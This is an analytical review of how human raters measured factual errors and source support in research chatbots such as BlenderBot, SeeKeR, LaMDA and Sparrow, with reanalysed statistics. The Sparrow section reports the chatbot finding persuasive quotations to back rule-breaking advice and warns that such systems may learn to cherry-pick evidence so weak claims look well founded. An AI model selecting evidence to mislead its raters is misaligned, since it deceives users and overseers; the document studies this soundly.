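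Automatic tests gave little reason to expect a large improvement. Only about a quarter of the bot's queries found a page that the human wizard had used, although other pages may have been just as useful. Knowledge F1 was 6.8 without search and 6.9 with it, compared with about 23 when the model was given the sentences the wizard had clicked. The searching bot's replies evidently contained little of what a human wizard would have looked up.

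### Judging while chatting

Each crowdworker played a randomly assigned character, so someone who never watched tennis might have had to play the Nadal fan. The worker chatted with one of the bots for 15 messages, eight of them from the bot. After each bot reply, the worker ticked every label that applied from "consistent", "engaging", "knowledgeable" and "factually incorrect". The definitions allowed a worker to tick both "knowledgeable" and "factually incorrect" for the same reply. ParlAI's *SeeKeR*, the project page of a later study that reused the task, gives the same definitions as the 2021 study.

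The laboratory raters could answer "unclear", but crowdworkers could only tick a box or leave it empty. An empty "factually incorrect" box may therefore mean that the reply was accurate, that it stated no facts, or that the worker did not know whether its claims were correct.

The later study, *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge* (Shuster, Komeili and colleagues, 2022), includes a screenshot of the task, in which the worker plays a railroad employee. The bot asks whether they have been to the Rio Grande Scenic Railroad in Alamosa, Colorado, and adds that it's beautiful there. The boxes for "knowledgeable" and "consistent" are ticked. To judge this reply reliably, the worker would have to know whether such a railroad runs from Alamosa, or look it up within the three minutes allowed for each message. The instructions also told workers that their partner might be a human, so they had little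 reason to flag a bot for describing a trip it had never taken.

Only the worker in the chat rated each reply. With one rating per reply, there is no agreement to calculate.

### A difference that chance could produce

The searching bot did better on all four boxes. The ranges in the table are approximate 95% intervals that treat every reply as independent.

| Box ticked | No search, 764 replies | Bing search, 757 replies | Difference in points |
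|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 66.5% | 76.1% | +9.6 (+5 to +14) |
| Engaging | 69.9% | 81.4% | +11.5 (+7 to +16) |
| Knowledgeable | 38.6% | 46.5% | +7.9 (+3 to +13) |
| Factually incorrect | 7.1% | 5.3% | −1.8 (−4.2 to +0.6) |

The bottom row amounts to about 54 replies against 40. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary from sample to sample, is

√(0.071 × 0.929 / 764 + 0.053 × 0.947 / 757) ≈ 0.0124

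or 1.24 points. The observed difference is about 1.5 times as large. If search had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in seven.

Even this overstates the evidence, because the replies were not independent. They came from nearly 100 conversations per bot, and all the replies in a conversation shared a topic and a rater. A worker who knows a lot about tennis may catch several errors in a chat about it where another worker would catch none. If each conversation has m replies and the ratings of any two have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With eight replies and a modest correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.7, so the standard error rises by about 30% and the difference in errors shrinks to 1.1 standard errors. If some workers rated several conversations, the uncertainty is even larger.

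The paper's threshold for significance is p < 0.01 on a t-test. On the published figures, the differences in consistency, engagingness and knowledgeability meet it if the replies are independent, but the difference in factual errors is far from significant. If the replies are correlated as described above, knowledgeability would narrowly miss the threshold too. Komeili and colleagues nevertheless conclude that search makes a bot show more knowledge and make fewer factual errors. Their ratings reasonably support the claim about knowledge but do not settle the one about errors. They would have needed about 2,800 independent replies per bot for an 80% chance of detecting a true fall in factual errors from 7.1% to 5.3%.

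### Replies that state no facts

The 5.3% and 7.1% rates of incorrect replies are shares of all replies, including small talk such as "I love tennis too, do you play?" Such replies were evidently common, since workers ticked neither "knowledgeable" nor "factually incorrect" for at least 48% of the searching bot's replies and at least 54% of the other bot's.

A better measure would be the share of replies stating facts that were incorrect. We can estimate this roughly by assuming that a reply stated facts if the worker marked it knowledgeable, incorrect or both. The paper doesn't report how often workers marked both, so the estimate is a range. If they never did, 45.7% of the replies without search stated facts, and the error rate is 16% (7.1 / 45.7). If every incorrect reply was also marked knowledgeable, only 38.6% stated facts, and the rate is 18% (7.1 / 38.6). For the searching bot, the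 range is 10% to 11%.

By this measure, search cut errors by more than a third instead of a quarter. The reduction is 2.1 to 2.5 standard errors if replies are independent, which is somewhat better evidence that search helped. The evidence is still weak because the workers' own ticks determine which replies count as factual, and workers may have left both boxes empty when they couldn't judge a claim.

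### SeeKeR and the first two BlenderBots

The later study compared three larger chatbots from the same laboratory, each with about 3 billion weights. BlenderBot 1, released in 2020, has no access to the web. BlenderBot 2 added web search and a long-term memory. The laboratory's announcement, *Blender Bot 2.0* (Facebook AI Research, 2021), described the newer bot's conversations as more knowledgeable and factually consistent.

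BlenderBot 2 reads several web pages and composes its reply in one step, and it can mix up facts from different pages or ignore them all. SeeKeR, the new system, divides the work into three steps. The same model carries out each in turn, with a marker in its input to indicate the current step:

1. **Search.** The model reads the conversation and writes a query. A search engine returns pages, and the system keeps five.
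2. **Knowledge.** The model reads the pages and copies out the most relevant phrase or sentences.
3. **Reply.** The model reads the conversation and the copied text, without the rest of the pages, and writes its message.

SeeKeR writes its reply from only a short extract, so it has fewer facts to mix up. But an error at an earlier step carries through to the reply. In one chat, the query "when was sorry created" was too ambiguous to find the right information. In another, SeeKeR gave the wrong birth year for the film director Wong Kar-wai because it copied 1956 from the film database IMDb. Wikipedia gives 1958.

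Shuster, Komeili and colleagues collected 100 conversations per bot, or roughly 800 rated replies. The last column of the table below applies the estimate from the previous section, with a range where the two limits differ.

| Bot | Web search | Consistent | Engaging | Knowledgeable | Factually incorrect | Incorrect, as a share of factual replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 1 | No | 75.5% | 78.7% | 36.2% | 9.14% | 20–25% |
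| BlenderBot 2 | Yes | 65.1% | 83.5% | 27.9% | 4.21% | 13–15% |
| SeeKeR | Yes | 78.5% | 90.4% | 46.5% | 3.94% | 8% |
| BlenderBot 1, new pre-training | No | 73.4% | 79.2% | 36.3% | 4.84% | 12–13% |
| BlenderBot 2, new pre-training | Yes | 71.9% | 76.0% | 67.9% | 4.49% | 6–7% |

The paper marks SeeKeR's lead over the next-best bot as significant for knowledgeability and engagingness but not for consistency or factual errors. SeeKeR and BlenderBot 2 differed by 0.27 points in factual errors, well within sampling error. Both made clearly fewer factual errors than BlenderBot 1, with a gap of about four standard errors if the replies are independent.

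Search may not be the reason. The bottom two rows show versions of the BlenderBots that received SeeKeR's pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of general text. The original bots had learned mostly from Reddit discussions, and SeeKeR's pre-training added a broad collection of other text. With this change and a slightly different architecture, BlenderBot 1's error rate fell from 9.14% to 4.84% without any search. Adding search lowered it only to 4.49%. Comparing these last two rates is a fairer test of search because the bots share their pre-training, and the raw rates are almost the same.

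Workers marked 67.9% of the searching bot's replies as knowledgeable, compared with 36.3% of the other bot's. Among factual replies, the searching bot's errors were about half as common. As a share of all replies, the two bots' errors were about equally common, because the searching bot stated facts about twice as often.

Search didn't reliably raise a bot's ratings for knowledge. Workers rated the original BlenderBot 2 about 8 points less knowledgeable and 10 points less consistent than BlenderBot 1, contrary to what the laboratory's announcement suggests. The bot could have scored lower on both because it mixed up or ignored search results, but the ratings alone can't confirm that.

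### The same bots, rated again

A few months later, in *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) repeated the evaluation with a successor that decides at each turn whether to search. They tested versions with 3 billion and 175 billion weights and rated the three older bots again. They again collected 100 conversations per bot, with characters from *Wizard of the Internet* and the same four boxes.

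| Bot | Consistent | Engaging | Knowledgeable | Factually incorrect | Incorrect, as a share of factual replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 1 | 87.0% | 93.9% | 14.7% | 5.1% | 26–35% |
| BlenderBot 2 | 83.0% | 92.5% | 22.9% | 3.1% | 12–14% |
| SeeKeR | 77.5% | 84.0% | 41.0% | 3.8% | 8–9% |
| BlenderBot 3, 3 billion | 80.6% | 89.0% | 46.3% | 3.3% | 7% |
| BlenderBot 3, 175 billion | 85.8% | 88.1% | 46.4% | 2.1% | 4–5% |

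BlenderBot 1's error rate fell from 9.1% in the earlier round to 5.1% in this one. The drop is about three standard errors, and more than twice the gap that Komeili and colleagues found between a bot with search and one without. BlenderBot 2 trailed BlenderBot 1 on knowledgeability in the earlier round but led it by a similar margin in this one. Random variation between replies is unlikely to explain these changes. The researchers may have run the bots with different settings, or the second group of workers may have used the boxes differently. Either way, rates from separate rounds are not comparable, even when the task and definitions stay the same.

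The last column is steadier, with nearly the same rates in both rounds for BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR. For BlenderBot 1, it rose while the raw rate fell. Workers marked 36.2% of BlenderBot 1's replies "knowledgeable" in the earlier round but only 14.7% in this one. Shuster, Xu and colleagues explain that this bot tends to make engaging statements without mentioning facts. Its raw rate of 5.1% therefore makes it look much more reliable than it was when it did make factual claims.

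The largest BlenderBot 3 had the lowest rate by both measures. The paper marks its 2.1% as significantly lower than the rates of BlenderBot 1 and SeeKeR, but not BlenderBot 2's.

The same problem arose in a test on recent news, where people compared single answers from the large BlenderBot 3 and from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model without search. They judged BlenderBot 3's answer more specific in 76% of pairs and more up to date in 82%, but split 51% to 49% on which was more truthful. InstructGPT more often replied that it hadn't heard anything about the topic lately, which is uninformative but not false.

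The laboratory also put BlenderBot 3 on a public website, where users could give any message a thumbs up or a thumbs down. A thumbs down opened a menu of reasons. Users marked 1.10% of the large version's 9,197 messages as "nonsensical / incorrect", and 1.25% of the small version's 15,088. These are not hallucination rates, partly because the category includes gibberish and users gave no feedback on about 93% of messages. Of the large version's messages that did receive feedback, users marked 16% this way.

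Users and crowdworkers also gave different reasons for disliking messages. Users chose "nonsensical / incorrect" for about 40% of their dislikes of the small version. Crowdworkers who read a sample of the conversations chose it for only 27% of the messages they disliked and put the rest under "off topic".

### Raters who could search the web

The SeeKeR study included a second test with very different results. Shuster, Komeili and colleagues took 100 topics from Wikipedia's list of current events for January 2022, such as the Rio Carnival and the prime minister of Haiti. They asked each model to continue the prompt "In recent developments we have learned the following about [topic]". Annotators who could search the web then judged whether the continuation contained some true information and whether it contained some false information.

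For this test, the researchers built versions of SeeKeR from GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, and compared each with the plain GPT-2 of the same size.

| Size | Some false, GPT-2 | Some false, SeeKeR | Some true, GPT-2 | Some true, SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 345 million weights | 68% | 54% | 15% | 34% |
| 762 million weights | 71% | 51% | 18% | 36% |
| 1.5 billion weights | 73% | 58% | 14% | 43% |

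Search reduced the share of continuations containing something false by 14 to 20 percentage points in all three comparisons. Each difference is two to three standard errors, so this is better evidence for search than the chats provide. More than half of the continuations written with search still contained something false. Adding "January 2022" to the largest version's search queries lowered its rate from 58% to 51%, but with 100 topics this difference could easily be due to chance.

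GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and no search, produced some true information in 58% of its continuations and some false information in 62%, so at least 20% contained both. The paper emphasizes that the smallest SeeKeR beat the much larger GPT-3, with false information in 54% of its continuations, but the 8-point difference is only slightly more than one standard error.

### Why one test finds 3% and the other 42%

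The models in the two tests were mostly different, but the researchers trained one 3-billion-weight SeeKeR for both tasks and entered it in both tests. Crowdworkers chatting with it marked 2.9% of its replies as factually incorrect, while annotators with web search found something false in 42% of its continuations. Its weights and minimum length of 20 tokens were the same in both tests, so a difference between models can't account for a gap of this size.

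Replies without factual claims explain part of the gap between 2.9% and 42%. They would explain all of it only if about 7% of the chat replies contained facts, since 2.9 is 42% of 7, but workers marked 43% as knowledgeable. Among factual replies, the rate in the chats was 6% to 7%, so the gap is still more than sixfold. If workers left both boxes empty on some factual replies, this explanation accounts for even less.

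The topics differed as well. A model asked about recent developments has to make claims about events later than most of its training text, while a bot chatting about tennis can stick to widely known facts. Another BlenderBot 3 evaluation suggests that task difficulty matters a good deal. When crowdworkers asked for help with tasks that required information from the internet, they judged 25% of BlenderBot 1's replies, 33% of BlenderBot 2's and 49% of SeeKeR's to be good. These figures don't show how many replies were false, because a reply could be accurate and still not be judged good.

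The remaining differences are in the raters' evidence and attention. One GPT-2-based SeeKeR model retrieved a web page that mentioned both the theater critic Terry Teachout and Michelle Alexander, then wrote that Teachout was the author of *The New Jim Crow*, which is Alexander's book. An annotator who looks up the book will quickly find the error. A crowdworker in a live chat would probably let it pass, since Teachout did write books and the title is real. The crowdworker also had to decide about four boxes and think of a reply, while the annotator judged only one sentence.

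The effects of topic, evidence and attention can't be separated, because all three changed between the tests. Raters in the 2021 study found 34.1% of replies from BART-Large without retrieval knowledgeable, close to the 38.6% that crowdworkers gave the same model trained on *Wizard of the Internet*. The two groups credited the model with correct information about equally often, but the crowdworkers flagged about a tenth as many errors. This suggests that evidence and attention matter a lot, though the topics and training conversations also differed. A direct test would be to give saved chats to new raters, let half of them search the web, and compare both groups' ratings with the original ones.

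If crowdworkers miss most errors, the small difference between bots with and without search is weak evidence that search has little effect. For example, if they notice one in eight false replies from each bot, the rates of 7.1% and 5.3% would imply true rates of about 57% and 42%. With raters who caught every error, 750 replies per bot would easily be enough to establish that difference. The proportional reduction would still be about a quarter, similar to the 21% to 28% in the test with annotators who searched the web.

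But workers may notice one bot's errors more often than the other's. A bot without search may invent a player who never existed, while a bot with search is more likely to attach a real title to the wrong person, as SeeKeR did with Teachout. If misattributions are harder to spot from memory than inventions, ratings without sources will exaggerate how much search helps.

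## Raters who check each reply against its source

With the right document, raters can check a claim they know nothing about, such as whether a scenic railroad runs from Alamosa. Some research teams therefore show raters a source, or have them find one, and ask whether it supports the reply. Trained raters answer fairly consistently, but their answers mostly measure how often claims are unsupported, which can be very different from how often claims are false.

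### Understanding first, then support

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues set out a detailed scheme called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021; published in *Computational Linguistics* in 2023). The scheme's central test is whether a rater could accurately put "according to the source" in front of the reply.

In one of their examples, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and learns that it was *Wonderwall Music*, from November 1968. The user then asks how old he was when it came out, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old". The rater judges this reply in two stages:

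1. **Is it understandable?** The rater sees the conversation and the reply, but not the source. Here "he" must be Harrison, and the age must be his age in November 1968, so the reply passes. If it had been "it was 25", the rater would have marked it as unclear and stopped there.
2. **Does the source support all of it?** The rater now sees a Wikipedia passage with Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the album's release date. The passage never gives his age, but subtraction does, so the reply passes again. A single unsupported detail would have made the whole reply fail.

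Rashkin and colleagues hide the source during the first stage because raters who have read it tend to fill the gaps in a vague reply without noticing.

The nine raters worked full-time in Hyderabad, India, and had no background in linguistics. The researchers trained them with a pilot round in which the raters had to justify every rating in writing. The researchers then corrected common mistakes and expanded the instructions. Five raters judged each reply, and the majority judgment became the final rating. Each rating took more than six minutes on average in the pilot and 73 seconds by the end.

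On replies to conversations from *Wizard of Wikipedia*, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.79 for support and 0.60 for understandability. Alpha was lower for understandability even though pairs of raters agreed on it more often (93% of the time, against 88% for support), because nearly all the replies were understandable and chance agreement was therefore high. On QReCC, a collection of question-and-answer conversations, alpha was 0.76 for support and 0.91 for understandability.

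Two of the researchers also rated 50 QReCC replies. The trained raters' alpha with these experts was only 0.54 on each question. Many of the disagreements about support concerned names. For one reply about a charity founded by John Mayer, the raters accepted as support a passage that called him only "mayer", but the experts did not. The raters had evidently settled on a shared reading more lenient than the experts', so expert raters would probably have reported lower rates of support.

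### The same document, very different scores

For the *Wizard of Wikipedia* test, the researchers gave each model the gold knowledge, so none had to search. They used 200 conversations per model and chose only replies to messages containing a question mark, to avoid small talk. Raters set aside 4% to 9% of items as malformed or impossible to judge.

| Who wrote the reply | Understandable | Supported, as a share of understandable replies |
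|---|---|---|
| Original 2018 model | 84.4% | 19.8% |
| T5, a general language model trained on these conversations | 98.4% | 39.8% |
| Dodeca, trained on many dialogue tasks | 100% | 60.1% |
| T5, steered toward the source | 99.5% | 92.4% |
| Human wizards | 100% | 15.6% |

All four models received the right source sentence, yet the share of supported replies ranged from 20% to 92%. Even perfect retrieval can therefore leave most replies unsupported. The steered version of T5 did well because its developers added tags to its input to keep replies close to the source, and had it generate a new reply when a draft departed from the source.

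The human wizards scored lowest because they often added their own thoughts and experiences, so a high score evidently doesn't mean good conversation. An irrelevant reply can also score well, because raters were instructed to ignore relevance. When a user asked in what era the British Invasion took place, one model listed the bands involved, and the reply passed.

On QReCC, Rashkin and colleagues also compared models with and without the source passage. When the smaller version of T5 had the passage, raters found 99.0% of its replies understandable, and 87.9% of those were supported. Without the passage, 57.8% were understandable, and 25.2% of those were supported. Raters checked both sets of replies against the passage, so a correct answer that the model gave from its weights could still count as unsupported. The 63-point gap in support therefore does not show how many false claims the passage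 prevented.

### LaMDA's three measures

In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) described a family of Google chatbots, the largest with 137 billion weights. LaMDA drafted a reply, then checked it by querying a search system, a calculator and a translator. In one conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, the draft said she had inspired Miró, though his career was nearly over before her first solo exhibitions. The searches found no evidence for this, and the final reply instead mentioned her background in Japanese flower arrangement, with a link to a gallery's website.

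The researchers defined three measures:

- **Groundedness** is the share of replies with supported claims about the outside world, out of all replies that make such claims.
- **Informativeness** is the share of replies with supported claims, out of all replies.
- **Citation accuracy** is the share of replies that cite web addresses for their sources, out of all replies that make explicit claims about the outside world, excluding well-known facts such as that horses have four legs.

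If 80 of 100 replies make claims and sources support 60 of those 80 replies, groundedness is 75% (60 of 80) and informativeness is 60% (60 of 100). A reply such as "That's a great idea", which makes no claim, lowers informativeness but leaves groundedness unchanged. The name "citation accuracy" is misleading, because as defined here a reply can count even if the cited page doesn't support it.

To collect training data, crowdworkers chatted with the model and marked which of its replies made claims about the world. Claims about people unknown to the public, such as "I baked three cakes last week", did not count, because the model could be playing a character. If three different workers already knew a claim to be true, the researchers treated it as common knowledge that needed no source. Otherwise, workers wrote down the searches they would use to check it and edited the reply to match the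 results. The common-knowledge rule avoids a lot of unnecessary checking, but it lets through any misconception that all three workers share.

The researchers had the models reply to 784 messages from *Wizard of Wikipedia*. Three crowdworkers judged each reply, and the majority decided. The paper describes this as checking whether a known source could verify the claims, but in the instructions the researchers asked workers, "Is B's response factually correct?" and told them to check every claim with a search tool. So the workers mainly looked for false claims, using whatever sources they found themselves, rather than judging whether LaMDA's own source supported the reply. They also had to answer "no" if a link in the reply didn't open, which could only lower the scores of models that gave links.

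The last two columns of this table are estimates. Dividing informativeness by groundedness gives the share of replies that made claims, and subtracting informativeness from that gives the share that made claims without adequate support.

| Model with 137 billion weights | Groundedness | Informativeness | Replies making claims | Replies with unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 57.9% | 41.3% | 71% | 30% |
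| Fine-tuned for quality and safety, no search | 67.9% | 50.5% | 74% | 24% |
| LaMDA, with search | 73.2% | 62.3% | 85% | 23% |

LaMDA's groundedness was 15 points higher than the original model's, but 10 of those points came from fine-tuning that involved no search. Adding search contributed about 5 points, roughly two standard errors. It also made the chatbot state facts more often, so the share of all its replies with an unsupported claim hardly changed. The two BlenderBots that shared their pre-training showed the same pattern in live chats.

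Thoppilan and colleagues also had crowdworkers write replies to the same kinds of messages. Workers made well-supported claims more often when they could use the search tools. LaMDA was more informative than workers without the tools but much less informative than workers with them. The researchers cautioned that these workers had little training and no incentive to write especially good replies. The researchers did not examine how the raters disagreed, so it is unclear how stable the majority verdicts were.

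### Sparrow's displayed evidence

Later in 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, by Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, presented Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot. Sparrow could search Google and show the rater up to about 500 characters from one of the results as evidence beside its reply.

Paid raters read an unfinished conversation and first decided whether the chatbot ought to search before answering. They then judged each candidate reply. If it came with evidence, they answered two questions:

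- Was the reply plausible, meaning "reasonable, on topic, could be true"?
- Did the evidence support it, in the sense of convincing the rater that it was correct?

For replies without evidence, the second question was whether quotations from the internet *could* support the reply. Finally, raters picked the best candidate. The plausibility question filters out replies that faithfully quote an irrelevant page. The AIS raters had to accept such replies.

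Raters judged 78% of Sparrow's factual replies that came with evidence to be both plausible and supported. The baselines used Chinchilla, the language model underlying Sparrow, with examples of good conversation in its input but no further training. "Best of eight" means that the system wrote eight replies and a scoring model trained on raters' judgments chose one, as was also done for Sparrow.

| System | Supported and plausible, when it showed evidence | Showed evidence when raters wanted it | Both, as a share of turns where raters wanted evidence |
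|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, always searches | 61% | 100% | 61% |
| Baseline, chooses when to search | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| Baseline, best of eight | 71% | 88% | 62% |
| Trained on good conversations, best of eight | 76% | 91% | 69% |
| Sparrow | 78% | 84% | 66% |

The first column favors systems that show evidence only when they have good evidence. Sparrow's 17-point lead over the baseline that always searched is very unlikely to be due to chance, but that baseline had to produce evidence even when its search results were poor. The last column multiplies the first two, so it counts missing evidence as a failure. By that measure, Sparrow's lead shrinks to about 5 points, which could easily be due to chance, and a system without Sparrow's final stage of training did slightly better. This measure somewhat understates Sparrow's performance, because when it showed no evidence, raters who had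 wanted some no longer wanted it about half the time after reading the reply. Excluding those turns would raise Sparrow's figure to about 71%.

Harder questions also lowered the rate. On questions from ELI5, a dataset of Reddit requests for simple explanations, a version of Sparrow that always searched scored 54%. GopherCite, an earlier DeepMind system that answered single questions, scored 59%. With 121 questions each, the two scores were not statistically distinguishable.

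These rates cannot show whether search makes a chatbot more accurate, because a chatbot that never searches has no evidence to rate. Some of the researchers therefore checked 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with a baseline that never searched. They first rated the claims in each reply using general knowledge and outside sources, ignoring any evidence Sparrow had displayed. They judged 63% of Sparrow's replies true, compared with 44% of the baseline's, excluding replies they were unsure about or that made no checkable claims. Including "mostly true" replies raised Sparrow's figure to around 80%.

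The difference in true replies is about three standard errors. Sparrow had received a lot of training that the baseline had not, so search may account for only part of the difference. The raters had built the system, and they would have known from the displayed evidence which chatbot they were judging. Still, this small check is better evidence about false claims than the much larger set of support ratings.

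### When support and truth come apart

In one live chat, SeeKeR took a wrong birth year for Wong Kar-wai from IMDb. A rater given that IMDb page as the source would correctly mark the reply as supported. In the AIS instructions, Rashkin and colleagues explicitly told raters not to consider whether the source was correct or trustworthy. They say a separate evaluation should cover source quality, and call support "necessary but not sufficient" for good text. Separating the two evaluations is sensible, but the second is still needed, and their study doesn't include it. Glaese and colleagues also didn't investigate whether Sparrow's sources were trustworthy. Thoppilan and colleagues accept that grounding doesn't guarantee accuracy. They argue that it lets users judge a reply by the reliability of its source, but this leaves users to check the source.

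A reply can also be true without support from its source. In an example from the AIS instructions, a chatbot replies that the New York subway opened in late 1904. The reply fails because the source gives only the year, even though the subway did open on October 27, 1904. Glaese and colleagues concede that their own standard, which accepts claims backed by common sense or by a trustworthy source, rules out some true statements. They defend it as cautious and practical for human raters. That is a good reason to use it when training a chatbot whose users want answers they can check, but a weaker reason to use it when estimating how often a chatbot is wrong.

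The size of the distortion depends on a quantity that support ratings leave out. If *s* is the share of replies that are supported, *a* the share of supported replies that are true and *b* the share of unsupported replies that are true, then

share of true replies = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

In the QReCC result, *s* was about 0.88 with the document and 0.25 without it, a 63-point gap in support. Suppose 98% of supported replies are true. If 60% of unsupported replies are also true, the model is right 93% of the time with the document and 70% without it, a gap of about 24 points. If only 10% of unsupported replies are true, that gap is about 55 points.

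A different problem arises when the chatbot chooses the evidence. Sparrow showed raters one short passage at a time, so they would not see a page that contradicted it or the paragraph that qualified it. Its scoring model was also trained on raters' judgments of which replies and passages were convincing. Such a system could learn to find better evidence, but it could also learn to pick quotations that make weak claims look well founded. Glaese and colleagues saw signs of the latter. When raters tried to make Sparrow break its rules, it often found convincing search results to support medical advice, financial advice or stereotypes, partly because the researchers had not blocked web forums.

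Sparrow's developers suggest that raters may need further sources or arguments when a quotation is out of context, and that other AI systems could supply them by challenging the first system's claims. They did not test this with Sparrow. LaMDA's procedure already avoided part of the problem because its raters ran their own searches, so the chatbot could not limit what they read. The AIS conversation tests avoided it by supplying the passage in advance, so their scores don't show how well a chatbot would do with evidence it had found itself.

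### Source checks since 2025

In more recent work, raters judge single sentences rather than whole replies. In *CiteEval* (2025), which covers answers to single questions, not conversations, raters see the question, the retrieved passages and an answer with numbered citations. For each sentence, they first classify the kind of context it draws on, then may correct its citations, and finally rate the original ones. An entire answer no longer fails because of one bad detail, and the corrections can show whether a better passage was available. A single yes-or-no verdict on a reply can't distinguish a sentence with the wrong citation from one that nothing supports.

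Researchers also use human raters to check automated ones. *MAVIS* (2025), a test of answers to questions about images, compared scores from the language model GPT-4.1 with those of three graduate students who had passed a trial of about 100 minutes. Two students rated each answer. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.59 for support, lower than for completeness (0.65) or relevance (0.66), so support was not easy to judge even for carefully selected raters.

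*DuSE-Bench* (2026) covers conversations about documents, but a language model judges the content of the replies. The benchmark scores accuracy separately from whether the reply cites the right sources, so a correct answer with a wrong citation loses marks only for the citation.

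## Human-written training dialogues that contain unsupported claims

Trained raters checked the human wizards' replies to questions in *Wizard of Wikipedia* and found that the passage fully supported only 15.6% of them. Chatbots trained on this dataset learn to imitate these replies, so they may also learn to disregard the document they are given. To investigate this, Dziri and colleagues checked human replies from three collections of conversations, and then replies from models trained on each collection. More than 60% of the human replies in every collection contained something the passage didn't support, and GPT-2's replies did so more often than the human replies it was trained on.

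### Five labels for a reply

The raters compared each reply with its writer's source passage and gave the reply one of five labels. The examples here are shortened from *Wizard of Wikipedia*.

| Label | Meaning | Passage | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | The passage supports everything in the reply. | Dragons are legendary creatures in the myths of many cultures. | The writer isn't sure where dragons originated, but knows that they feature in myths around the world. |
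| Hallucination | The passage doesn't support the reply. | Time-travel stories often involve changing history. | The writer's favorite version of time travel is in a Harry Potter story. |
| Partial hallucination | The passage supports only part of the reply. | Love covers a variety of emotional and mental states. | The writer agrees that people portray romance as impossible acts, then gives the definition of love. |
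| Generic | The reply is vague and conveys no facts. | Hard rock began in the mid-1960s. | "Are you a fan of hard rock?" |
| Uncooperative | The passage supports the reply, but the reply misleads or ignores the other speaker. | Marketing is used to create, keep and satisfy customers. | Someone who can't find a job asks what the writer does, and the writer defines marketing. |

A true reply can still be labeled hallucinated, because the provided passage is the only accepted evidence. In a conversation about *The Social Network*, one person correctly said that Justin Timberlake is in the film, but the researchers list the reply as hallucinated because the passage was a plot summary that didn't name him. Opinions also count as hallucinated, and so can repeating something the other speaker has just said.

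The raters also labeled the role of each reply in the conversation. *Disclosure* reveals the speaker's opinions, feelings or experiences, and *edification* gives information that is in principle objective, whether or not it is correct. The remaining labels cover advice, agreement or disagreement, questions, and acknowledgments such as "OK".

### Most human replies went beyond the passage

The two expert raters were students with a background in linguistics, who trained by writing justifications for 50 of their ratings. They labeled 200 randomly chosen replies from each of three collections: *Wizard of Wikipedia*; CMU-DoG, in which people discuss films using Wikipedia articles; and TopicalChat, which covers many subjects and draws on Wikipedia, Reddit and news articles. The raters' agreement on the five labels, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.89 on *Wizard of Wikipedia*, 0.85 on CMU-DoG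 and 0.83 on TopicalChat.

| Human replies from | Wholly hallucinated | Partly hallucinated | Total hallucinated | Entailment | Uncooperative | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wizard of Wikipedia* | 19.7% | 42.3% | 62.0% | 24.1% | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| CMU-DoG | 61.4% | 5.1% | 66.5% | 16.2% | 4.1% | 13.2% |
| TopicalChat | 46.8% | 17.1% | 63.9% | 22.9% | 0.5% | 12.7% |

The totals are too close to rank the collections, but the wizards were far more likely than the other writers to mix supported and unsupported material in one reply.

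Four crowdworkers, selected through a 14-question test and a pilot round, then labeled another 4,000 wizard replies and judged 74.4% wholly or partly hallucinated. Kappa was 0.75 on a separate task in which three workers judged each of 500 replies. Agreement was good within both groups, but the workers' rate was 12 points higher than the students'. That gap is more than three standard errors, so the workers were probably stricter or missed more of the support in the passages.

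Both rates can include facts that wizards took from Wikipedia, so neither measures how often wizards made things up. Passages in *Wizard of Wikipedia* average about 27 words because wizards usually clicked a single sentence, but the wizards had about 61 sentences on the screen. If a wizard clicked one sentence and also used a fact from the next, the raters would have to call that fact unsupported. The study doesn't report how often this happened.

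Personal disclosure made up 50.9% of the hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia, 56.2% in CMU-DoG and 61.5% in TopicalChat. If those shares apply to the totals in the table, other kinds of unsupported content account for about 30%, 29% and 25% of all replies, respectively. These estimates are rough because a reply can contain both an opinion and an unsupported fact. Even so, the hallucination rates would probably fall by half or more if opinions were not counted.

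### Models that had the right passage

Dziri and colleagues next trained three models on each collection and gave them the passage that went with the human reply, so none of them had to search. GPT-2 simply received the passage and the conversation as one text. DoHA, which builds on BART, processes the passage and the conversation separately as it writes. CTRL is a version of GPT-2 that learns to follow tags asking for impersonal replies that stay close to the source. The same two students labeled 200 replies from each model on each collection. These are the results for *Wizard of Wikipedia*:

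| Who wrote the reply | Wholly hallucinated | Partly hallucinated | Total hallucinated | Entailment | Uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human wizards | 19.7% | 42.3% | 62.0% | 24.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-2 | 66.0% | 15.2% | 81.2% | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| DoHA | 39.6% | 28.9% | 68.5% | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| CTRL | 31.0% | 5.0% | 36.0% | 19.5% | 42.0% |

The models are given the right document and don't have to search for it, so these hallucinations all come from failing to use it. In one test, someone asked what the chatbot thought about cinematography, and its input included an encyclopedia definition. GPT-2 replied that it was studying cinematography in school and had been doing photography for over 15 years. DoHA wrote that it enjoyed the art, borrowing a few words from the definition, while CTRL repeated nearly all of the definition.

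Every model in the study was given passages, so the study can't show how much the passages helped. GPT-2's 81.2% also isn't comparable with FiD-RAG's 7.9% in the 2021 study, because the raters in that study looked for false claims rather than unsupported ones.

Dziri and colleagues conclude that models amplify the hallucinations in their training data. The evidence is strong for GPT-2, whose hallucination rate exceeded that of the human replies by 15 to 19 points on all three collections. DoHA clearly exceeded the human rate only on TopicalChat (78.0% against 63.9%), and its gaps of about 6 points on the other two could be due to chance. CTRL roughly matched the human rate on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat. The comparison is slightly uneven because the human replies came from the training conversations and the model replies from the test conversations.

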